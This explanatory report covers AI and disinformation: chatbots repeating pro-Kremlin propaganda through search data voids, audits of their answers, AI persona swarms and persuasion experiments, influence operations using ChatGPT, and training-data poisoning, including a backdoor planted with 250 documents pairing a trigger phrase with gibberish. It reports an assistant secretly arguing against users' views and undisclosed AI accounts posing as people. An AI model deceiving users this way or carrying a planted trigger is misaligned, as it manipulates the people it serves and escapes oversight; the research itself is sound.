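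Asking the damaged model to criticise and revise its own answers increased its errors. Feedback from GPT-4o-mini worked much better, and after six rounds the model skipped its reasoning about as rarely as the original model did, though some of that improvement came from the stronger model's knowledge. The damage persisted after a modest amount of retraining, but that doesn't show it is permanent. A developer could retrain on much more clean text or go back to a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the junk.

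One objection is that the experiment only confirms "garbage in, garbage out". Xing and colleagues reply that popularity is not a usual measure of data quality, and that they show how the damage appears and how long it lasts. This is a fair defence of the popularity result, but it is less convincing for the other results, since it isn't surprising that a model trained on very short texts gets worse at long ones.

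The researchers have also become more cautious. An earlier version, *LLMs Can Get “Brain Rot”!*, which they submitted to a 2026 conference, described the experiments as a way to "causally isolate data quality". The current version presents the work as a pilot study and limits its findings to Twitter posts and the models tested. The change is justified because the junk and control posts differed in several ways. No independent team appears to have published a replication.

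### What the tweets imply about bots

Xing and colleagues did not check which posts came from bots, and their main definition of junk would miss many bot posts because these often get no engagement. A short post with no engagement would be in neither set, and a long one could be in the control set, which represented better text. A spammer could get a short post into the junk set by buying engagement, since 500 fake interactions cost little more than a euro at the average price NATO StratCom COE paid in 2025. But the most popular short posts probably include many jokes and remarks by real people.

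Sorting by content comes closer to identifying spam, because it counts repetitive and promotional posts as junk. The effect of this junk on reasoning disappeared when a fifth of the posts in the mix were high-quality, and filtered web corpora are far more varied than that mix. The experiment gives developers good reason not to finish a model's training on a large block of viral tweets, but it provides little evidence that the bot posts now in training data are making models worse.

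## When chatbots find propaganda on the live web

Estimates differ widely on how often chatbots repeat propaganda they find by searching the web. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) found that leading chatbots repeated false claims spread by the pro-Kremlin Pravda network in a third of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found a rate of 5%. The two teams asked different questions and scored the answers differently.

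### From a question to a cited answer

In many chatbots, the model decides whether to search the web. If it does search, it turns the user's question into one or more queries. A search engine ranks pages for each query, largely by how well they match it and how reputable they appear. The model then writes its answer from passages on some of the top pages and usually links to a few of them.

Propaganda reaches a chatbot when the search engine ranks it highly, and the user's wording can make that more likely. A question that assumes a false story is true tends to produce a search query that closely matches the pages telling that story.

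Such pages are common in search results on subjects that matter to Russia. Tonneau and colleagues searched for 20 pro-Kremlin narratives, using both neutral and slanted queries. The share of sampled results that supported the narrative was 36% in Russian, 20% in English and 8% in Hindi. If each result had an independent 20% chance of supporting it, a chatbot that read five would find at least one such page about two-thirds of the time:

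1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

Real search results for the same query tend to be similar, so this is only a rough guide. But a chatbot will often retrieve propaganda on these subjects, and it matters a lot whether it then repeats, disputes or ignores the claim.

Companies can correct these errors without retraining the model, for example by removing a site from the search results. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Bing stopped showing AI summaries for the failed queries NPR had sent to Microsoft. NewsGuard's *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection* says that adding two NewsGuard datasets to commercial models as filters eliminated the false claims tested, while the same prompts drew Russian disinformation from the top ten chatbots a fifth of the time. NewsGuard sells such data, so independent tests would be more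 convincing. None of these fixes changes what a model learned in training, such as a tendency to describe governments that control their press more favourably.

### Why one audit found 33% and another 5%

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Ten | Four: ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok |
| Questions | 15 false stories, each tested with three styles of prompt | 13 yes-or-no questions, each asked 32 times |
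| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counted as repeating a claim | Stating it as fact, or with only a caveat urging caution | Confirming it |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | 33.6% (151) | 5% (21) |
| Answers that linked to Pravda sites | 12% (56) | 8% (34) |
| Funding | No outside funder named | None for this study, though it grew out of two grant-funded projects |

NewsGuard used three styles of prompt. In the first, an "innocent" user asked whether a story was true. In the second, the user assumed that it was true. In the third, a "malign" user tried to generate misinformation, sometimes including instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards.

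One of the stories was that President Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, which was never available in Ukraine. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots repeated the story as fact. Alyukov and colleagues asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" and told the chatbots to begin with yes or no, which makes the story easier to reject.

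The choice of prompts could account for most of the gap. If NewsGuard's innocent prompts had failed only 5% of the time, the other two styles would have had to fail 48% of the time to produce its overall result:

(5 + 48 + 48) / 3 = 33.7

NewsGuard's report does not break down its results by prompt style, but a later audit shows that a question's wording can affect which sources chatbots cite. For *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) put 15 questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots in five languages, for 300 answers in all. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London-based think tank, published the audit with support from the European Media and Information Fund. Chatbots cited sources attributed to the Russian state in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased questions and 24% of answers to questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian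 view.

Other differences made a lower figure more likely in the academic study. Three of its 13 questions concerned claims that major news outlets had widely debunked. Another five came from NewsGuard's audit, where rebuttals had appeared almost seven weeks before the academic test. The study left out six of NewsGuard's ten chatbots. Asking each question 32 times shows how consistent the chatbots are, but 13 questions are still a small sample of Russian propaganda.

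Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for counting answers as failures even when they flagged a claim as doubtful. The second criticism is only partly fair, because a weak caveat can leave readers misinformed. When NPR asked about a story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed it to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The chatbot didn't say until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

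Links to Pravda are a poor measure of how often chatbots repeat its claims. In the academic study, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers but never linked to the network. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that linked to Pravda, most of which did not endorse the claim. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood.

### Grooming or data voids

NewsGuard concluded that the network was deliberately targeting AI models, a practice known as LLM grooming. It noted that one of the network's English-language sites had only 955 visitors a month, so human readers seemed an unlikely target. It also quoted John Mark Dougan, the former Florida police officer linked to DC Weekly, who told officials in Moscow in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His remark shows that a Russian propagandist had the idea, but he was not speaking for Pravda's owners.

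Alyukov and colleagues think that data voids explain the results better. A data void is a search topic with few reliable pages, so poor sources rank high. None of the 96 answers to the three questions on well-known claims linked to Pravda, while 34 of the 320 answers to the other questions did. If flooding the web had worked broadly, they argue, Pravda links would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

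Copilot linked to Pravda all eight times it was asked whether American laboratories were developing biological weapons in Armenia, but never when the question was about Ukraine, even a narrow one about two dozen CIA laboratories there. The Ukrainian version of the story is famous and many outlets have debunked it. This suggests that whether Copilot links to Pravda depends more on coverage of the wider subject than on how specific the question is.

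This evidence doesn't rule out grooming. A network that publishes on everything will appear in searches on topics nobody else has covered, and that may be enough for its owners. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could target data voids, but they doubt that Pravda does, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk instead of concentrating on obscure subjects. In *AI and Data Voids* (2025), Sadeghi, who co-wrote the NewsGuard audit, also describes propaganda as exploiting gaps in online information, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

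The same page can be published to groom chatbots and rank highly in search because of a data void. These audits are evidence against the stronger claim that volume alone can overwhelm good coverage when a chatbot searches the web, but they can't show how the same pages might affect a model in training.

### One false claim before and after a fact-check

Suppose a propaganda network invents a story about a secret weapons laboratory in a small Armenian town, and 40 websites copy it. Nobody else has written about the laboratory. When a user asks whether it exists, a chatbot that reads the top five search results finds five pages that agree, although they all come from one source. It may well answer yes and cite several of them.

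A news agency then publishes a fact-check. If the search engine chose five of the 41 pages at random, it would include the fact-check only 12% of the time (5 / 41). If there were four copies instead of 40, the search engine would always include the fact-check. Flooding can therefore hide a rebuttal by taking up the available places.

But search engines don't choose pages at random. If this one ranks the news agency first because of its reputation, the chatbot reads one rebuttal and four copies. The fact-check only has to be among the pages the chatbot reads, even if the copies outnumber it, because it can explain where the story came from and why it is false.

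Some false claims never get a fact-check. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) gives the example of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village that Russian state media falsely reported as captured. News outlets seldom report that a village has not changed hands. When asked about the claim eight times, Mistral Large gave answers ranging from "no evidence" to a plain yes. Claude Sonnet 5 attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and noted that it had found no independent confirmation.

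GDI built all its questions from data voids. Mistral and Claude each gave 128 answers and repeated the contested or false claim in about 70% of them, but they did not always present it as true. Mistral did so in 48% of the answers that repeated a claim, or about 34% of all its answers, and Claude in 28%, or about 20% of all its answers. GDI chose the hardest questions it could find, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

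GDI also tried blocking 191 sites from Claude's search results. The sites appeared in 30 of 34 answers without the blocklist and in one with it, but the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed (10 without it and 13 with it). The sample is small, but the result makes sense if the problem is a lack of reliable pages on the subject, which blocking other sites does not fix.

NPR reports that a working paper by University of Zurich researcher Morgan Wack found the same pattern more generally. AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

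### Links that lend a propaganda site credibility

Search engines treat a link partly as a recommendation, and a link from a well-regarded site counts for more. In Google's original formula, each page passed most of its score to the pages it linked to, divided equally among them. The formula did not account for why someone added a link, so an article that debunked a false story could raise that story's ranking by linking to it.

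ISD's *Link by link* (2025) found that hundreds of webpages linked to Pravda articles, including pages from news outlets, fact-checkers and academic institutions. More than 80% of those reviewed treated the articles as credible. In The Guardian, Down (2025) also reported ISD's warning that even links from critics make search engines and chatbots more likely to surface the network's pages. Search engines keep their current formulas secret, so outsiders can't tell how much these links help.

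Wikipedia's links to the network probably do less to raise its search ranking, because Wikipedia asks search engines not to count them. But chatbots can still pick up claims that Wikipedia editors took from Pravda. CheckFirst's *“Pravda” Network* reports that when the company asked chatbots about the network's content, none warned users about the source. Alyukov and colleagues later found 30 answers that linked to Pravda but did not support its claims. Only one of these answers identified a Pravda site as a known source of disinformation, and ten presented the matter as "conflicting reports".

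Social media posts can have a similar effect. DFRLab found links to the network in X's Community Notes, the corrections users add to other people's posts. Grok also cites posts on X directly. In Maristany de las Casas's audit, it quoted journalists from Russia's RT and influencers who often repeat RT's material. ChatGPT cited an RT article that an Azerbaijani website had republished, so a filter that blocked only RT's own address would have missed it.

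### The audits of 2026

Some of the most alarming figures come from counting citations. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a study by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, examined chatbot answers about international conflicts. State-aligned propaganda appeared in 57% of them, according to AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026). The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reported that Reporters Without Borders found most chatbots give users access to Russian outlets under EU sanctions. Such access matters for enforcing the sanctions, but a chatbot can cite a Russian outlet while rejecting its claims.

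The British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models to see how chatbots handled claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Prigozhin-founded organisation connected to Storm-1516. About one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, another 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

NPR and NewsGuard got better results in July 2026, when they asked six popular chatbots 30 questions about recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Half the questions were neutral and half assumed the story was true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

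Unlike most audits, this one also compared chatbots with the search engines people might otherwise use. A search failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the falsehood. Chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than the search engines did, but the AI summaries above search results did so more often. Google objected that the questions were rare and that some supposed failures contained useful context.

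Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer, which counted as a failure to debunk.

In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models for ISD before the US midterms of November 2026. In June, they collected 2,400 answers, in English and Spanish, to questions about voting in ten states. A quarter of the questions contained false or misleading election claims, such as claims of noncitizen voting. The models refuted 91% of these in English and 89% in Spanish, and affirmed only 11 of 600. The citations showed no sign that anyone had successfully manipulated the models.

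The chatbots had more trouble with ordinary questions about how to vote. Their answers were outdated or wrong 12% of the time in English and 18% in Spanish. Every model except Gemini gave an old deadline for Arizona voters to fix a problem with the signature on their ballot. No propaganda was involved, and de la Fuente and colleagues think current information was hard to find.

They caution that the good results on false claims may not extend to new or local rumours, because they mostly tested controversies that journalists had already covered. Even in these tests, the models did worse on broader concerns than on specific past allegations of fraud. Five of the six models failed to refute a misleading question about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina.

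## AI personas and AI persuasion: what was predicted and what has been seen

Researchers have warned that AI could run large numbers of fake people who remember past conversations, adapt to their audience and work together with little human help. Influence operations already use AI to write articles, invent journalists and automate routine work, but investigators have not documented a large campaign that ran mostly by itself. In experiments, AI was more persuasive than expert humans in long conversations, but it had far less effect when a chatbot worked its arguments into everyday use.

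### The swarm prediction

The best-known version of the prediction comes from *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in 2026. The paper defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they say, adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond, need minimal human oversight, and can work across several platforms.

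An ordinary botnet, such as the one that spread Doppelgänger's posts, repeats material its operators prepared, whereas a swarm would need little more than a goal. If an operator wanted to weaken support for a new tax in one city, the software would find online communities that discuss local politics and create a persona to suit each, perhaps a shopkeeper in one and a student in another. The personas would chat about other things for weeks. When the tax came up, they would try several arguments, compare reactions and pass the most successful versions to one another.

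Schroeder and colleagues first discuss the harm of false consensus. Twenty people who reach the same view independently are better evidence than one person repeating it, but a reader can't tell those twenty people from twenty personas run by one operator. Schroeder and colleagues also predict personalised mass harassment, contaminated training data, and ordinary users retreating into private groups. They present these harms as conditional on how platforms rank posts and what they reward.

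In a follow-up paper, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) reported no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They distinguish a swarm from two simpler arrangements, in which people use AI to produce content or centrally manage a set of AI personas. They expect operations that combine people and AI to come before autonomous ones.

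### Which parts work in experiments

Small language models can now keep a persona consistent, and they can run on ordinary computers, where no AI company can see or block what they write. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) gave four small models eight personas, ranging from far left to far right, and had them reply to 180 discussions from a Reddit debating forum. The models kept to their assigned style, tone and politics, and their replies became more extreme when they had to answer a counterargument.

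A language model, not a person, scored the 11,520 replies. It was a version of one of the four models tested, so it scored some of its own output. Olejnik did not measure persuasion or run any accounts. The experiment therefore supports the claim that software can write and check persona posts without human help, but not that the posts would persuade anyone.

Experiments also suggest that AI agents can coordinate. Schroeder and colleagues cite research in which groups of agents developed shared norms without a central command, though this was in a laboratory, where no platform was trying to remove them.

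However good its memory, an AI persona needs an account that lasts, and AI makes posts cheaper to write without making accounts easier to keep. When NATO StratCom COE bought fake engagement in 2025, X removed 82% of the accounts behind it within five weeks. If X kept removing accounts at that rate, about 3% would last ten weeks (0.18 × 0.18). A carefully run persona might last much longer than those cheap accounts did.

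### A Russian-linked site before and after AI

DC Weekly, the fake Washington newspaper that helped Storm-1516 spread its stories, began using AI around 20 September 2023. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) uses that change to make a rare before-and-after comparison of a real operation.

Until then, the site had copied articles almost word for word, mostly from Russia's RT and the right-wing American site The Gateway Pundit. Afterwards, its operators used a model to rewrite stories, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. They sometimes published the model's notes by mistake. According to one, the article favoured Republicans and Trump, as instructed. Others showed that the operators also used AI to score source articles by importance, presumably to help choose which to use.

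The site then published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before the change. Output had slumped in the two months just before the change, so comparing with those months would have exaggerated the increase. The articles also covered a wider range of topics, with more about crime, guns and international news.

The researchers tested persuasion by having 880 Americans read articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the change and ten after it. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with an article's main point. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site equally credible with either set of articles.

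AI let DC Weekly's operators take a mainstream story and add their own slant. It also produced wording that would get past both a simple search for copied text and the software that removes duplicates from training corpora. Cheaper writing can't be the whole benefit, because the site was already getting text almost free by copying it.

Other things may have changed at the site at the same time, so the study doesn't prove that AI caused the whole increase. The study measured what the site published, not how many people read it. At DC Weekly, people used AI to produce content, which is the simplest of the arrangements above.

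### What AI companies have caught

OpenAI rates influence operations on a six-point impact scale, and few have risen above 1 or 2, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two exceptions, a Russian operation rated 5 and an Iranian one rated 4.

The Russian operation ran the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank in Latin America whose leader, Mia Clark, was an AI persona. The operation mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. Operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for fake audio recordings. In one recording, released during protests in Bolivia in May 2026, a supposed water company employee warned that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this.

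Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the center recruited local researchers, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians and produced much of its published material themselves. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, reports that the operators also had ChatGPT prepare updates for their bosses. Some of these updates discussed wages, hiring and firing, which helped OpenAI conclude that the group controlled the center.

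The Iranian operation invented seven journalists and pitched their articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to real publications. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. That is about one article per persona per month:

100 articles / (7 personas × 15 months) ≈ 0.95

A small human team could have kept up that pace without AI. The operation also generated batches of social media comments, which got few likes or replies. It did better when it got material past editors, because one of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers.

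The high ratings reflect how far the material spread. Fact-checkers and officials responded to the Russian claims, but their responses don't show how many people believed them. OpenAI concluded that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) also describes accounts that used invented American and Chinese immigrant personas, and asked ChatGPT for code to log in and manage interactions automatically on several platforms. DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) cites an Anthropic report on Iranian state propagandists who used the company's Claude model to draft the doctrine for their campaigns. The 1,140 Twitter accounts that Yang and Menczer found in 2023 look more like automated personas, but their posts did not show that they adapted or planned together.

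These reports cover only operators who used the companies' own products. Olejnik argues that covert operators have good reason to avoid such products because the provider can discover and ban them. The Russian and Iranian operators used ChatGPT anyway, but others may be running open models on their own computers. The lack of documented swarms is therefore good evidence that none has had a large, visible effect, but weaker evidence that nobody is trying to build one.

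### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Academics ran the closest thing to a public test of AI personas. In April 2025 the moderators of Reddit's ChangeMyView forum revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had posted AI-written comments there for months without telling users. People on this forum post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Some of the AI accounts had invented personal histories, including those of a trauma counsellor and a rape survivor. For some comments, a second model first guessed the poster's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts.

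The researchers reported in a draft that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human ones. Olejnik cites this as a sign that AI comments can be more persuasive than human ones, especially when personalised. After an outcry about the lack of consent, the researchers decided not to publish the study, and the university's ethics commission issued a warning.

The comparison is weak because the researchers did not randomly assign posters to human or AI replies. Many human comments on the forum are quick remarks, while every AI comment was a deliberate attempt to persuade. The forum's users also invite others to change their minds, which most people on social media do not. The researchers checked each comment before it went up, so the accounts were not autonomous. The experiment is better evidence about detection. AI accounts with invented lives took part in a busy forum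 for months, and users learned of them only because the researchers told the moderators.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran a much stronger test of persuasion. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a randomly assigned person or AI, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how much further each kind of partner moved people's ratings than the control conversation did.

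| Persuader | Preparation | Change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Seven days' notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Practice against the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
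| AI | An instruction to persuade with information | about 12.9 |

The debaters included four world champions, and the best persuaders could win £1,000. None of the 275 people in the first two studies did reliably better than the AI.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and tied with the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

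A fake persona posing as a student would give itself away if it answered every remark instantly with 300 words, so it would have to give up much of the AI's advantage. It would still argue about as well as a coached champion, and an operator could run thousands of such accounts.

AI also changed behaviour more than human canvassers did. In a final study, participants talked with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that formerly raised money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

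Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations after four and a half months. The participants had volunteered for paid studies, and their conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. An operator on social media would have to find people willing to argue with a stranger for that long.

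### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in three American states. After the voters had used it normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

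For one group, the assistant followed an instruction to argue secretly against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so only when this fit naturally into the conversation, such as after a question about jobs or money. A second group used the assistant without this instruction. A third group also used it without the instruction, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

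| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change on three questions about basic income (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval for the change in support (percentage points) | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The 1-point change is indistinguishable from zero. The 0.034 estimate on the three-question scale is more precise and just reaches statistical significance in the one-sided test the researchers used.

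The difference arose partly because the assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention. After five weeks only a third had seen one, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app for all three groups.

To estimate the effect on people who did receive the argument, the researchers divided the average effect by 0.51, the increase in the share of people who had at least one such conversation:

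0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is still only a fifth of the effect of one open conversation, so the message itself must have been weaker too. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. Over eight weeks, people averaged 1.8 covert conversations if the assistant argued against basic income and 3.0 if it argued for it, so they saw only about 100 to 160 words of such sentences.

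Even this mild campaign made people in the covert group slightly more likely to say that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. If a company had its assistant argue more often or more forcefully, more users would probably notice.

The experiment made persuasion easier in some ways, because few Americans have firm views on basic income and the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. But it may also understate the danger, because a company could train a model to persuade instead of just giving it instructions. Velez and colleagues also point out that small effects can decide close elections. If a third of voters used such a chatbot and 1% of them switched sides, the margin would change by about 0.7 points.

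The study tested what happens when a company manipulates its own chatbot, which is different from running a swarm of fake people. A fake persona on social media can join political arguments already under way, whereas a chatbot has to wait for someone to ask about a subject such as the economy. But the persona will rarely hold anyone's attention for long. Nobody appears to have run a comparable long experiment with such personas.

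### Is supply or demand the limit?

In 2023 Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They wrote that false stories were already plentiful but most people saw few of them, because demand and attention were limited, so producing more would change little. They also thought that better-written falsehoods would add little, since cruder ones already worked on the people who wanted them, and that there was little evidence for personalised persuasion.

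The opposing argument is that AI removes limits on operators. At its height in 2016, Russia's operation published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week with 400 people, or two or three pieces per person, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. A language model could write as many in minutes. Schroeder and colleagues add that a swarm could test and improve its messages far faster than people can. DiResta argues that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but she leaves open whether those campaigns influence public opinion.

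Both sides have been partly right about quantity. DC Weekly more than doubled its output with AI, so AI does increase supply. But most of the operations OpenAI has exposed found hardly any audience, as Simon, Altay and Mercier would expect. Quality seems to have mattered most for getting past editors. Polished English helped the Iranian personas place articles that their operators could not have published under their own names. DC Weekly's readers, however, found AI text no more convincing than copied text.

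The 2023 argument has held up less well on persuasion, because live conversation with an AI persuades people far more than research on advertisements and articles would suggest. Attention still limits the total effect. If 1% of an electorate had a conversation like those in Hackenburg and colleagues' studies, average agreement across the electorate would move by about 0.13 points at first (1% of 12.9) and about 0.02 points several months later. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts that AI can persuade people but thinks turning that ability into real-world influence may be harder.

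So far, there is little evidence from elections for the swarm prediction. Schroeder and colleagues note that deepfakes appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, but their appearance does not show that they had an effect. Chatbots had few opportunities to sway voters before the 2026 US midterms. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for late September, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%. No published study appears to show that AI personas changed the result of an election in these years, though few studies were designed to detect this.

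Both sides worry that AI will erode trust. In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, Simon argues that AI is unlikely to change election results significantly in the near future, but could steadily erode trust in institutions. Schroeder and colleagues expect people to trust one another less once they know that much of what they read may come from AI, and to accuse real users of being bots. People already make such accusations, but it is unknown how much AI has added to them.

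Limited attention is also less of an obstacle if an operator writes for machines. CyberScoop's *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (2026) reported in October on a coordinated network of fake local news sites across 14 US states. Researchers believe it was built to make chatbots favour certain candidates. Such a site doesn't need its own readers if a chatbot repeats its claims to a voter who asks about a local race. ISD's reassuring results from June provide little evidence about obscure local races, where reliable pages are scarcest.

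## Deliberate poisoning and model collapse: what was predicted and what has been seen

Operators who write for machines can also target training data. In a 2025 experiment, 250 planted documents were enough to make language models produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a secret phrase. This doesn't show that 250 propaganda articles could change a model's political leanings. The other predicted threat, model collapse, can happen without an attacker. Researchers can produce it in the laboratory, but mostly by discarding real data that developers can keep. Nobody appears to have confirmed either kind of damage in a commercial model, although about a quarter of the web pages that crawlers can reach now contain AI-written text.

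### 250 documents and a secret phrase

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Earlier studies assumed that to plant one, an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, for example 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, the attacker would have to write 260 million of them.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents paired a trigger phrase with random text so that a model would write gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise.

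The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 meant noticeably garbled text, and the trigger caused a rise of more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

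A fixed number of poisoned examples probably sufficed because the trigger appeared nowhere else, so adding 20 times as much ordinary text did nothing to contradict the planted pattern. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution.

Gibberish is a fairly harmless outcome. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The company also points out that attackers' main difficulty is getting text into a training set. At the 0.13% rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for web comments, an operator would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 comments in a corpus like Olmo 3's.

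### Could 250 articles change a model's politics?

Unlike a secret phrase, a contested topic is one that other people have already written about. If a corpus contains 100,000 documents about a war, 250 propaganda articles add 0.25% to them. If it contains only 250 documents about a particular village, the same number of propaganda articles would make up half of the documents about it.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, tested how much this balance matters. They continued training models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 well-established facts, such as the capital of France, and varied how much of the text was false. When 10% was false, the models chose the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to between 27% and 33% when half the text was false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% was. The added training text covered only these facts, so the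 experiment probably overstates the effect of the same mixture in a full training run.

However, an experiment by Graf and colleagues suggests that competing text gives less protection than this implies. They trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on web text, adding short comments that recommended one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When the comments made up 0.001% of the training tokens, the largest model favored the promoted company in 63.7% of test comparisons, up from 52.5%. That was about 520,000 tokens, not much more than the 250 documents contained, but supplying that many would take roughly 10,000 short comments.

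The number of planted tokens also seems to have mattered more than their share of the training text. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, shifted by 9.5 points after about 260,000 planted tokens, which were 0.01% of its training text. The largest model shifted by 11.2 points after twice as many planted tokens, although they were only 0.001% of its training text.

But the test questions closely resembled the planted comments, and few web pages say outright that pilots prefer Boeing, so there may have been little competing text. Most of the effect also disappeared once the researchers trained the models to follow instructions, with 2.3 of the largest model's 11.2 points remaining.

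During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts falsely claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. Police had taken legal action against 183 people over fire-related offences, but had charged only 24 of them over fires they allegedly lit on purpose. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) continued training a model on 100 passages from these posts, mixed with other text, then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

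Fifteen of the model's 36 answers included the claim that people had been arrested for arson. The claim appeared in three answers from models trained on corrected versions of the posts and in one from models trained on neutral text. Ten of the 12 prompts did not mention arson, and these produced 13 of the 15 claims. The model often repeated the story of the arrests without the false number, so an audit that checked only the number would have missed much of the effect.

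The hundred passages made up 1.76% of the text in this extra training, about 11,000 times the share that the 250 documents had in the largest model's training. The results also varied a lot across three runs of the experiment, from two to eight claims in 12 answers.

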